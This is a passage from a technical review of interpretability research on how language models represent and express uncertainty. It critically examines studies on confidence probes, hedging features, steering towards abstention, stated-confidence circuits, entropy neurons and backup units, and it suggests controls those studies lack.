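Large models often cope well with the loss of one layer, so the researchers also ran 2,000 trials in which each layer had a 20% chance of being removed. They used regression to estimate how much each layer contributed to accuracy and to the probe's output. The two sets of estimates were significantly correlated in all but one combination.

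Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence comes mainly from the process that produces the answer, not from separate reasoning about uncertainty. But information about the answer and about confidence often reached the last token through attention heads in different layers. And when they asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the word "Google" made the probe more confident but the correct answer, also "Google", less likely. They suggest this is because some attention heads suppress copying words from the question.

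### Why the same layer need not do the same work

Each MLP layer of Llama 3 8B has about 14,300 neurons, so ablating a whole layer can hide separate mechanisms. Suppose 50 of the neurons help retrieve the answer and 50 others encode how familiar the subject is. Setting the whole layer to zero removes both groups, so accuracy and confidence change together even though they depend on different neurons. Ablating each group separately would reveal the difference.

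Two mechanisms can also respond to the same damage because one depends on the other. If a later mechanism set confidence according to how strongly the model recalled an answer, damage to recall would change confidence too, but an intervention on the later mechanism would change confidence and not the answer. In the causal tracing experiment, interventions generally had a larger effect on the probe than on the answer. This might indicate such a mechanism, or the two measures may respond at different rates.

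Interventions may also damage the model in general, particularly when researchers replace a layer's output with zero. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that removing an early or late MLP layer sometimes leaves a model unable to write coherent text. Comparing the result with shuffled layers doesn't rule out general damage, because a layer that matters for everything will also matter for both accuracy and confidence. A useful control would be a probe for something unrelated, such as the topic of the question. If its output changed with accuracy as closely as the confidence probe's did, the result would be weak evidence about confidence.

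Causal tracing does less general damage, but it has a similar weakness. Zeroing a person's name removes everything the model knows about that person, and restoring the name brings it all back. A probe for whether the person is a politician might therefore recover at the same locations.

The choice of questions also favoured finding a shared mechanism. The causal tracing analysis left out questions where the model gave the correct first token a probability of 5% or less, since there was almost no correct answer to restore. The excluded questions include those the model answered confidently but wrongly, where confidence and correctness diverge. The researchers had also trained the probe to predict correctness, so some agreement between the two measures was likely from the start.

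The experiments are evidence against the idea that a model computes confidence in layers that play no part in answering, but they don't show whether the same neurons contribute to both. They also don't compare recall with ambiguity or conflicting evidence, so they can't show whether different kinds of uncertainty share a mechanism.

### Features for uncertainty and features for error

Confident errors are central to *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, by Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026). They studied sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 7,000 MMLU questions to find the features and another 7,000 to test them. They computed the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer options on each question. They labeled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain,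 and left out the middle half.

To find features related to uncertainty, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct answers. To find features related to error, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct answers. Each comparison varies one property and holds the other constant. They kept features that were significantly more active in the uncertain or wrong group, and sorted them by whether they passed one comparison or both:

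| Features more active with | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 |
| Incorrectness only | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both | 102 | 934 |

The researchers then removed features by setting them to zero at the last token of the question. Removing a single uncertainty-only feature reduced accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma, with the largest drops in late layers. Removing an incorrectness-only feature changed accuracy by only −0.03 points on average in Llama and −0.01 in Gemma, and barely changed entropy.

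For the features associated with both properties, they first removed each candidate separately and kept those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then removed all the remaining features together (55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma) on the held-out questions. For comparison, they removed random active features, with the same number in each layer and the same screening:

| Model | Features removed | Accuracy | Entropy |
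|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Associated with both | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Associated with both | 67.85% | 0.278 |

This is good evidence that the selected features affect entropy more than typical active features do. The gain in accuracy is much smaller, about 77 questions out of 7,021 in Llama and 14 in Gemma. The lower entropy may not be an improvement. An entropy of about 0.2 nats corresponds to giving one option 95% and another 5%, but Llama was right only 63% of the time, so it had probably become badly overconfident.

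Patel and colleagues describe uncertainty and correctness as "distinct internal phenomena", but the suppression results don't establish this. Suppressing the uncertainty features changed the model's behaviour, while suppressing the incorrectness-only features had no effect. We would expect the same pattern if the uncertainty features simply have more influence on the output. There is some reason to think they do, since their activity differed by up to six standard deviations between the groups being compared, and that of the incorrectness-only features by less than 0.8. The researchers used a random control only for the features associated with both properties, and did not match the other two sets with equally active features.

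Some of the incorrectness-only features may also have been selected by chance. The researchers tested thousands of features at the 5% level and did not correct for the number of tests. About 2.5% of features with no relation to correctness would pass a two-sided test in the required direction, so 10,000 unrelated features would produce about 250 false positives. Removing these features would have no effect, and they would not predict errors on new questions. The second prediction is consistent with the finding that classifiers trained on the incorrectness-only features did little better than random guessing.

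The label "only" means merely that a feature failed to reach significance in the other comparison, possibly because there were too few questions. When the researchers divided questions at the median entropy, which added the middle half, just 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness-only features kept that label. Most of the others became associated with both properties. Patel and colleagues reply that the stricter cutoff picks out the clearest cases, and that these are the features they found to be inert. That reply would be good if the features reliably predicted errors.

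Error may have no mechanism of its own. When a model confidently gives the wrong capital of a country, it may be doing exactly what it does when it gives the right one, but using a wrong association it learned in training. The model would then not need to represent the error at all. The absence of influential error features fits this account at least as well as it fits two separate mechanisms.

The study intervened on several groups of features and measured two outcomes, so it comes closer than the others to testing for specificity. But it reported average effects over all the held-out questions. If removing a feature corrected 30 confident errors and made 30 uncertain correct answers wrong, the average effect on accuracy would be zero. Reporting the effects separately for the four combinations of confidence and correctness would show whether this happens.

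### Early attention failures and late MLP failures

Errors might also differ in where they start. In *DUD* (short for "decoupled update dynamics"), Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that some errors begin when attention layers mishandle the context, and others when MLP layers fail to retrieve stored knowledge. Their method measures the two kinds of layer separately. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four sets of questions.

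They added noise to the model's input vectors and then restored the output of one attention or MLP layer to its normal value. Each layer received a score based on the average probability of the answer's tokens:

S = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

A score of 1 means the layer restored all the lost probability, and 0 means it restored none. Most scores were negative, so restoring a single layer usually made the answer even less likely. Bu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the clean layer and its noisy surroundings, and treat a large negative score as a sign of fragility.

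Attention scores separated correct from incorrect answers in roughly the first six layers, and MLP scores fell sharply in layers 20 to 28. The researchers trained a classifier to predict errors from both sets of scores across all layers. In Llama on HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.858, against 0.793 with attention scores alone and 0.787 with MLP scores alone. This suggests that the two kinds of layer carry partly different information about errors, although the combined classifier had twice as many inputs.

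The evidence that they correspond to different causes of error is much weaker. If early layers revealed failures to use context, removing their scores should hurt the classifier most on questions that come with a passage. If late layers revealed failures of memory, removing theirs should hurt it most on questions without one. The losses in AUROC for Llama don't follow this pattern:

| Questions | Passage provided? | Loss without layers 1–10 | Loss without layers 22–32 |
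|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.098 | 0.049 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| HotpotQA | No | 0.073 | 0.057 |
| TriviaQA | No | 0.087 | 0.049 |

The late layers mattered most on SQuAD, a reading test, and the early layers mattered more on TriviaQA than on SQuAD. Models also differed in whether attention or MLP scores peaked at earlier layers. In Qwen, MLP scores predicted errors best at layer 15 and attention scores at layers 22 to 26, which is the reverse of attention failing early and MLPs failing late.

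Another result on SQuAD shows the same difficulty. At layer 24, a score counted as unusual if it passed a threshold set from correct answers. The error rate was 16.8% when neither score was unusual, 28.0% when only the attention score was, 61.7% when only the MLP score was, and 72.0% when both were. An unusual MLP score was therefore a better sign of error than an unusual attention score, even though the answers were in the passage.

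The scores depend on how much the noise lowered the answer's probability. Suppose restoring a layer lowers that probability by 0.20. The score is about −0.7 if the noise had reduced the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, but −10 if the noise had reduced it only to 0.58. A large negative score can therefore mean that the noise barely affected the answer.

Most importantly, Bu and colleagues labeled answers only as correct or incorrect, mainly by how closely the wording matched a reference, so confident and hesitant errors received the same label. They used their interventions to produce scores for a classifier and did not test whether intervening on attention changes context errors more than memory errors. Their results concern whole layers and don't separate kinds of uncertainty.

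### Uncertain errors and confident errors

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made finer distinctions between errors. They gave 4,000 PopQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and allowed the models to reply "I don't know". For each question they recorded the model's most probable answer, chosen token by token, and five random samples. They then sorted the wrong answers into groups, including these three:

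- **Knowledge-available errors:** at least one of the samples was correct.
- **Uncertain errors:** none of the samples was correct, and the model repeated its wrong answer in at most two of them.
- **Confident errors:** none of the samples was correct, and the model repeated its wrong answer in at least four of them.

A correct sample could be a lucky guess, so it doesn't prove knowledge of the fact. Sadeghi and Becker therefore say that these groups describe which answers the model can produce, not its knowledge.

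They steered the models along a direction towards "unknown", computed from the difference between average states. To make comparisons fair, they scaled each push to have the same average effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text. They compared every direction with a random one under the same limit.

Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident errors. When the model could reach a correct answer, steering rarely led it to give that answer. Steering towards "unknown" can therefore stop some wrong guesses, but it doesn't help the model retrieve a fact.

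A single mechanism could produce the gap between uncertain and confident errors, so the gap alone doesn't establish separate mechanisms. When a model always picks the most probable token, steering changes the reply to "I don't know" only if it lifts that option's logit above the leading answer's. Suppose steering raises the logit of "I don't know" by 2 relative to every other answer. The model now abstains on a question where "I don't know" trailed by 1, but not on one where it trailed by 5, even though steering changed the logits equally in both cases. Comparing the logit changes in the two groups would show whether steering raises "I don't know" more on uncertain errors than on confident ones.

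The experiment also had no second intervention with a larger effect on confident errors, so it can't show a double dissociation. The failure to correct knowledge-available errors is hard to interpret too, because there is no particular reason to expect a push towards abstention to produce the right fact.

The study's main result is relevant to any search for category-specific directions. The direction that best detects a property is often different from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

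w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average states of two groups, Σ describes how much the states vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. A small λ favours entries that separate the groups reliably, and a very large λ gives the plain difference in averages. Suppose two groups differ by 1 in each of two entries, but the variance within groups is 1 in the first entry and 9 in the second. With λ near zero, the first entry gets nine times the weight of the second. The plain difference gives them equal weight.

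For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that steered best were closer to the plain difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property. The separation was less clear for "unknown". Even so, finding different probe directions for ignorance and ambiguity wouldn't show that the model acts on different directions, because the questions in one group might just vary more along some entries than those in the other.

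### Steering four kinds of doubt

Only one of these studies compares uncertainty by source. Braun and colleagues built a separate direction for each of four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. They used Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small.

The researchers started from published lists of 61 expressions of doubt, such as "ambiguous", "unexplained" and "contradictory", and 348 words associated with certainty. They used a text-similarity model to sort the words into the four categories. For each word that was a single token, they estimated which direction in the residual stream would make the model more likely to produce it. They did this by averaging, over ordinary text, how a small change in an earlier layer affects the final layer. For each category, they subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt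 words.

Finally, they made the four directions perpendicular:

U = B(BᵀB)^(−1/2)

where the columns of *B* are the original directions and the columns of *U* are the adjusted ones. Because of this step, the right angles between the final directions are not evidence that the model separates the categories. For example, two directions with a cosine of 0.9 are only 26 degrees apart. The adjustment turns each one outwards by 32 degrees, and they end up perpendicular.

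Braun and colleagues steered Qwen3.5 by adding one direction at a time in layers 32 to 54 of 64 while the model read the question. Each added vector was typically a few per cent of the length of the model's state, and at most 17% in the examples they report. They also added the ambiguity direction to 50 consecutive tokens in the middle of the model's reasoning. Steering could make the model hesitate over simple questions, so the directions can affect its behaviour.

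It is unknown whether each direction raises only its own kind of doubt, because the steering results are individual examples rather than counts over many questions. To test this, researchers could steer the model along each direction on the same set of plain questions, then have a judge who doesn't know which direction was used classify the doubts the model expresses. If the directions are specific, ambiguity steering should mostly produce remarks about multiple meanings, and incompleteness steering should mostly produce remarks about missing information. Steering along random directions at the same strength would show how much doubt comes from disturbing the model at all.

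Braun and colleagues did check for specificity when they applied the same method to emotions. Among 1,262 online comments that people had labelled as negative, the sadness direction identified the sad ones with an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for a direction for negative feeling in general. The anger and fear directions also beat the general one. An equivalent check for uncertainty would use only uncertain questions and test whether the ambiguity direction identifies the ambiguous ones better than the general-uncertainty direction does. This would compare one kind of uncertainty with another, though it would still be a test of prediction.

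The ambiguity-encoding neurons of Zhang and colleagues don't fill this gap, because those researchers did not test steering on questions with missing information.

### Could the separation be only in the words?

Even if steering with the four directions produced four clearly different kinds of reply, it could have done so without affecting anything that detects ambiguity or missing information. The researchers built the ambiguity direction to promote words such as "ambiguous", so adding it should make the model more likely to write them. Once the model has written that a question is ambiguous, it will tend to continue by describing two possible meanings.

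Braun and colleagues show that their overall uncertainty score captures more than a count of doubt words. For reasoning of similar length, the number of different doubt words predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.59, depending on the model, while a score based on all four directions reached 0.66 to 0.68. Their full method, which also uses output entropy, worked equally well on Gemma's reasoning when it contained none of the doubt words. But these results are about predicting errors, not separating the categories.

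A better test used 12 pairs of prompts for each category and avoided words that explicitly expressed uncertainty. One ambiguous prompt described two vans with different capacities and then said that "it" was three-quarters full, while the matching clear prompt named the van. In one incomplete prompt, nobody had recorded one of the charges in a bill. In one conflicting prompt, two equally reliable documents gave different opening balances for the same account.

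For each category, the researchers averaged the difference in the model's state between the uncertain and clear versions, then looked for the words whose directions best matched it. In Qwen3.5, "ambiguous" was the second-best match for ambiguity out of 248,320 tokens. For conflicting evidence, "controversial" was second, and the top matches for incompleteness included words for "cannot" and "unable" in several languages. The best matches across all four categories had cosines of 0.093 to 0.122, compared with about 0.06 for random directions.

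So the categories are not entirely a product of the word lists, but they overlap a great deal. The cosines between the differences for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence were 0.51, 0.60 and 0.65. If each difference is the sum of a part common to all three and a part of its own, all these parts are perpendicular, and the common part makes up a fraction *c* of each difference's squared length, then the cosine between any two differences is also *c*. Under these assumptions, somewhat over half of each difference's squared length is shared.

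The shared part may have more to do with the reply than with the uncertainty. The clear versions of the example prompts each have one numerical answer and the uncertain versions don't, so a signal that no number is available would appear in all three categories. Some of the apparent separation could also be noise, because each category has only 12 pairs and random errors in the averages make two directions look less alike than they are. Splitting each set of pairs in half and comparing the halves would show how large this effect is. If the two halves of the ambiguity set had a cosine of only 0.65, the categories would differ from one another no more than those two halves do.

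The model's own words may have affected this test too. For these three categories, the researchers measured the model's state at the marker that ends its reasoning. If the model had already written that the question was unclear, the state could reflect that sentence rather than the question itself. Measuring the state at the end of the prompt, as they did for general uncertainty, would avoid this.

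Researchers could test the separation more directly by changing the model's state on the same prompts. They could remove the ambiguity difference on both ambiguous and incomplete prompts, then do the same with the incompleteness difference. They could record the model's next action instead of its wording, for example by letting it choose between asking the user a question and searching for a missing figure. If the results differed by category, they could rank MLP neurons by how strongly they push along each difference, then ablate the top neurons to see whether the separation extends to individual neurons.

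## Whether output probabilities, hedging words and stated scores share a mechanism

A unit may be involved in several kinds of uncertainty but affect only one way of expressing it. A model can express uncertainty by spreading its output probabilities, writing "might", declining to answer or stating a low score. "Confidence neuron" is a fair name for a unit if changing it affects all four, but a unit that affects only one needs a narrower name, such as "hedging neuron" for one that affects only words like "might".

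The weak correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found between these measures don't show whether the measures share a mechanism. Two measures could depend on the same unit and still correlate weakly, because each also depends on other things, such as the model's threshold for declining to answer or its tendency to state scores of 90 or above. To test for a shared mechanism, researchers have to find a unit using one measure, intervene on that unit, and record the effect on another measure.

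### Hedging features in Qwen3-4B

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) ran this kind of test on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. They used 450 short stories, of which 150 settled the question and 300 left it open. In one example, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. If the story rules out white and black, the stamp is in the yellow case, but if it rules out only black, the stamp might be there.

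The researchers looked for units among the features of transcoders. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. They searched layers 20 to 29, using stories that the model had answered correctly, and ranked the features in two ways. For selectivity, they compared each feature's average activation in the two kinds of story:

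d = (mean in settled stories − mean in open stories) / standard deviation

They called a feature certainty-specific if *d* was above 0.2, uncertainty-specific if it was below −0.2, and shared otherwise. For causal contribution, they took the 500 most selective features and estimated how far each one pushed the model's final state along the direction

t = mean(W_is, W_did) − mean(W_might, W_could)

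where W_is is the part of the unembedding matrix that produces the logit of "is", and so on. The estimate included indirect effects through other features. They then averaged the two ranks, so a feature that ranked 40th on both measures beat one that ranked 3rd on selectivity and 200th on causal contribution. They excluded features that were more active in one kind of story but pushed towards the words for the other.

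Next, they suppressed the top 20 uncertainty-specific features in the open stories where the model had hedged correctly. When they multiplied their activations by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, correct hedging fell from 99% to 69%, 39% and 16%. When they set the activations to zero, it fell to 0%, and the model mostly wrote "is" or "did" instead. Suppressing 20 random features had no effect.

Suppressing the top 20 certainty-specific features in the settled stories left accuracy at 100%. A small effect might not have changed accuracy, but it could have lowered the probability of "is" or "did", which stayed at 0.80.

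Features rank higher if they push towards "might" and "could", so the ranking partly guarantees the effect on hedging. This makes random features a weak control. The results on replies that were not used in the ranking are more informative.

### From hedging to abstention and scores

Mazzaccara and colleagues also gave the model the same stories with two other instructions. One told it to reply "I don't know" if the story didn't determine the answer, and the other asked for a confidence score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). They then boosted the 20 uncertainty features in the open stories where the model had wrongly expressed certainty. The results below are for activations at three times their normal value:

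| Way of expressing uncertainty | Open stories with a wrongly certain reply | Errors corrected by boosting |
|---|---|---|
| "Might" or "could" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score below 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The abstention result is evidence that the features do more than promote two English words. The researchers also boosted the features on Chinese and Italian translations of the stories, again only where the model had made errors. Accuracy on open stories rose from 64.1% to 70.6% in Chinese and from 43.9% to 57.2% in Italian.

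However, they boosted the features only on errors, and in every one the model should have been more doubtful. An intervention that made the model doubt everything would also have corrected these errors. Boosting the features in the settled stories would show whether the model then declines questions it can answer. The researchers also report random-feature controls for suppression but not for boosting.

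The failure on scores is hard to interpret. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the features could not overcome a saturated prediction, since the model already gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 on these errors. But boosting the features had raised the probability of a hedging word from 0.11 to 0.95, a change of about 5 in log-odds. An equal change in the other direction would have cut the probability of "5" from 0.95 to about 0.11. So the features have less influence on the score than on hedging, unless the probability of "5" was much closer to 1 in many cases.

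The scores may also measure something else. In an open story, "it might be" is the correct answer. The prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", so a model that was certain the question had no definite answer could reasonably reply with a 5.

"Hedging features" is therefore a safer name than "uncertainty features". These features have some influence on abstention, but there is little evidence that they affect stated scores.

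### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara and colleagues propose that the suppression results are lopsided because certainty is the model's default and uncertainty overrides it. In their account, a broad group of features active in both kinds of story pushes the model towards "is". A small group of uncertainty features can outweigh the broad group, but when the uncertainty features are not active enough, the model gives a confident answer.

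The activations fit this account. Fifteen uncertainty-specific features supplied half of the direct contribution to the hedging words, while certainty-specific features contributed almost nothing to "is". In the stories where the model wrongly wrote "is" or "did", only 43.5% of the uncertainty-specific features were active, at about two-thirds of their usual activation.

If the account is right, confidence is the default when nothing signals doubt, so a search for "confidence neurons" could fail in a model that has "doubt neurons". Researchers also couldn't assume that a unit that lowers confidence has a counterpart that raises it.

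But the default may come from the wording of the sentence rather than from certainty. The researchers started each reply for the model with words such as "The stamp", which are naturally followed by "is" whatever the story says. The pattern might reverse in a format where replies usually begin with a hedge. Suppressing 20 features could also fail because many others have the same effect, whether or not those others are specific to certainty.

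The study covers one model with 4 billion parameters, with its usual written reasoning turned off, and the stories used in the study test simple logic rather than knowledge. As the researchers acknowledge, the study also has the limitations of transcoders, and a result about 20 features doesn't show that 20 neurons, or any particular number, control hedging.

### Where a stated score comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced stated confidence through Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question with the answer it had given earlier, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The request came after the answer, so the model's state at the line break directly after the answer could not reflect it, because a language model's state at each token depends only on that token and earlier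 ones.

That line break nevertheless carried information that affected the reply. The researchers took the model's average state there on the 25 questions with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest, using only correct answers. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. A similar intervention at the colon that ends the prompt, just before the reply, worked in later layers, 30 to 35. The intervention had no effect at the token just after the line break.

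The order of the layers suggests that the model evaluates its answer at the line break and later passes the result to the colon. To check that the line break didn't just carry the content of the answer, the researchers copied the model's state there from one question to a second. The model's stated confidence moved towards its confidence on the first question, although the prompt still contained the second question and its answer. Copying between two questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

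They also tested whether the model needs these positions by mean-ablating its state at one position and layer at a time ("noising"). Noising the line break or the colon partly disrupted the stated level, but noising the token after the line break did not. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, noising the line break had no effect, while noising the colon still did. The researchers found information about confidence spread through the written reasoning, especially near its end, and suggest that the model can collect it from there at the colon.

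In another experiment, the researchers blocked attention between the positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 9. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed up to about 21% of the scores, while stopping it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control. The model therefore doesn't seem to compute its score afresh when asked for it.

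This evaluation uses more than the output probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as their average and minimum, together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The state at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering, restoring or noising the model's state at the last token before the answer, which produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, did not change the stated confidence.

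This is good evidence that a stated score is not just a readout of the answer's probabilities. It is much weaker evidence that the two depend on different neurons, because an MLP uses the same neurons at every position. A neuron in layer 23 could respond to doubt both just before the answer, where it affects the answer's probabilities, and at the line break, where it affects the score. The interventions at single positions would miss this overlap. Ablating the neuron at each position in turn and measuring the effect on both outputs would reveal it.

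### Steering the score and the answer

Stated confidence is also easy to change in smaller models. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were, using 11 prompts that invited different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the model's average internal state when it reported low confidence from its average when it reported high confidence. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the resulting direction could lower its average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 48.1% to 17.8% or raise it to 87.7%.

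In those runs, the model stated its confidence without answering the question. When it gave both an answer and a confidence score in one reply, stronger steering also made its answers less accurate. Steering along this direction therefore affects more than the score, although the loss of accuracy could reflect general disruption rather than a shared confidence signal.

Miao and Ungar argue that the model represents its likely accuracy and its stated confidence separately. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probes that best predicted the two had nearly perpendicular weights, with a cosine below 0.04. But when they used differences between average activations instead of probe weights, the cosine was 0.26 for prompts that asked only for confidence and −0.63 for prompts that also asked for an answer. The angle depends on the prompt and the method, so the near-zero value is weak evidence for separate mechanisms.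 Sadeghi and Becker's work gives another reason for caution, since the direction that best detects a property often isn't the one that best changes it.

### Abstention and two signals of confidence

A model's decision to abstain might depend on its output probabilities, the evaluation behind its stated score, or both. In their study of abstention, Kumaran and colleagues looked for both signals in Gemma 3 27B at the last token before a multiple-choice answer. A linear probe at that token explained 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence (the rescaled probability of the chosen option) and 39% of the variation in stated confidence.

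The two signals were largely independent. Calibrated confidence alone explained only about 12% of the variation in stated confidence, so most of what the probe decoded about the stated level didn't show in the output probabilities, and the reverse was also true. This result describes what a probe can decode, but doesn't establish which signal the model uses when it declines.

Steering in that study could raise abstention from 28.2% to 66.5% or lower it to 7.0%. Steering towards high confidence also moved probability away from the option to decline and onto the real answers. The experiment provides causal evidence for only one of the two signals, because it did not measure stated confidence under steering.

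Kumaran and colleagues estimate that the shift in probability accounted for 67.1% of the effect on abstention, and a change in the rule for converting confidence into a choice for another 26.2%. These figures don't show that a separate confidence signal preceded the choice. The option to decline was one of five numbered choices, and the model always gave the most probable one, so it declined exactly when that option was more probable than every real answer. A measure of how far probability moved between the real answers and the option to decline was therefore bound to predict the choice.

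In a later experiment, reported in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence before telling them that they could abstain. Each model then received its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by more than 0.05 AUROC, in 7 of 8 combinations of model and dataset. Calibrated output probabilities did so in only 2 of 8.

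Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever this estimate fell below a threshold, the estimate would predict abstention perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran raised this possibility and tested it by removing the part of stated confidence that calibrated probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention, but it predicted correctness at close to chance.

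Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 31B along a direction specific to stated confidence, and this shifted the model's later abstention. The direction was taken from the model's state before the option to abstain appeared. Kumaran proposes that the stated score and the abstention both draw on an earlier state, a readiness to stand behind the answer, and does not conclude that the score causes the abstention. This is the clearest sign that two expressions of uncertainty share a mechanism, although many neurons may contribute to that direction.

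### What entropy neurons can reach

Entropy neurons are poor candidates for a mechanism common to all four expressions because they write to the residual stream after the last attention layer, so attention can't carry their output to later token positions. An entropy neuron that is active while the model writes an answer can affect a score the model states afterwards only by changing which answer token the model samples.

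An entropy neuron could still act when the model writes the score or chooses whether to decline. But if it only rescales the logits, its effect on a sampled reply depends on which option has the higher logit, as it does for copying. Suppose the model can only answer or decline, and the logit for declining is 1 lower. The model then declines 27% of the time, and halving the logits raises this to 38%. If the logit for declining is 1 higher instead, halving the logits lowers the rate of declining from 73% to 62%, so the model becomes less cautious even though its output distribution is again less confident.

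These are predictions for an ideal entropy neuron. Real ones also directly raise the logits of some tokens and lower those of others, and this effect is strong in the Pythia models. It could favour "might" or "I don't know". Stolfo and colleagues didn't test this, so their experiments justify the name "entropy neuron" but not the broader "confidence neuron".

### Transfers with a causal test

The table below lists interventions for which researchers chose the units using one expression of uncertainty and measured the effects on another. It includes Huang and colleagues' role-sensitive entries, whose selection depended partly on abstention.

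| Units chosen using | Effect measured on | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | Abstention | Qwen3-4B | 30 of 82 errors corrected |
| Hedging words | Stated score | Qwen3-4B | 1 of 241 errors corrected |
| Stated confidence | Abstention | Gemma 4 31B | Abstention shifted |
| Position that produces the answer's first token | Stated confidence | Gemma 3 27B | No effect |
| Role and abstention | Self-rated willingness to reason | Llama 3 8B | Rating rose from about 4.9 to 7.6 |
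| Role and abstention | Hedging words | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | More confident phrases per hedge, but also more hedges in Llama |
| Role and abstention | Output entropy | Mistral 7B | Entropy fell sharply |

Huang and colleagues' set of about 180 entries has the widest range of measured effects, but different entries may cause different effects. Testing smaller groups would show whether the same few entries affect abstention, ratings and entropy.

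These studies leave untested several cases where steering one expression of uncertainty might change another. Kumaran and colleagues could repeat their steering of abstention and also ask the model for a confidence score. The experiments on stated confidence could add questions with free-form answers and count the hedging words. None of the experiments in the table involves an intervention on individual MLP neurons, so they can't identify a neuron that affects more than one of the four expressions.

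## What a null result on a causal test implies

Several of the interventions described so far had no detectable effect. For example, suppressing certainty-specific features left Qwen3-4B's answers unchanged, and boosting its hedging features almost never lowered a stated score that was already near its maximum. A null result alone does not establish either that the unit has no role in the behaviour or that the test was too weak to detect one.

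A null result is stronger evidence against a neuron's claimed role when the test was more likely to detect a real effect. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that a neuron affects hedging and that it doesn't, and their test has a 5% false-positive rate. If the test would detect a real effect only 11% of the time, the probability of a null is 89% if the effect is real and 95% if it isn't. A null should therefore lower their belief in the effect only from 50% to about 48%. If the test would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a null should lower their belief from 50% to about 17%.

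The number of prompts affects this detection rate, but a backup component, a saturated measure or a bug in the code can hide a real causal role however many prompts researchers use.

### Duplicates and dormant backups

Suppose two neurons each carry a signal of doubt with a strength of 3, and a later component responds to the larger of the two. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the signal at 3, while ablating both reduces it to 0. Both single-neuron tests would give a null result, even though the model's hedging depends entirely on the pair.

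*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) examines a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, three attention heads help the model predict "Mary". Ablating all three changed the gap between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

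The backups are even easier to miss than the main heads. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a unit that does nothing. To find backups, they rank units by how much each unit's ablation effect grows when the main heads are removed. This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

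They also tested whether any equally damaging ablation would have exposed the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth and in their effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing.

Researchers could use the same method after a null result for an uncertainty neuron. They would ablate the neuron, remeasure the effects of other units and look for any that had become more important. They could then ablate any such units together with the neuron. The method is less well tested on neurons, since Gong and colleagues worked with attention heads. They also had a well-documented set of backups only in GPT-2 Small.

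### When only the whole set matters

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report a more extreme case. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked its units by how much their activations changed. They set the top unit to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took 3 to 45 units. Perplexity typically stayed near normal as the set grew and then rose suddenly. In Llama 3.3 70B, setting seven units to zero raised perplexity from 5.41 to 3.86 million and reduced the model's scores on seven benchmarks to zero.

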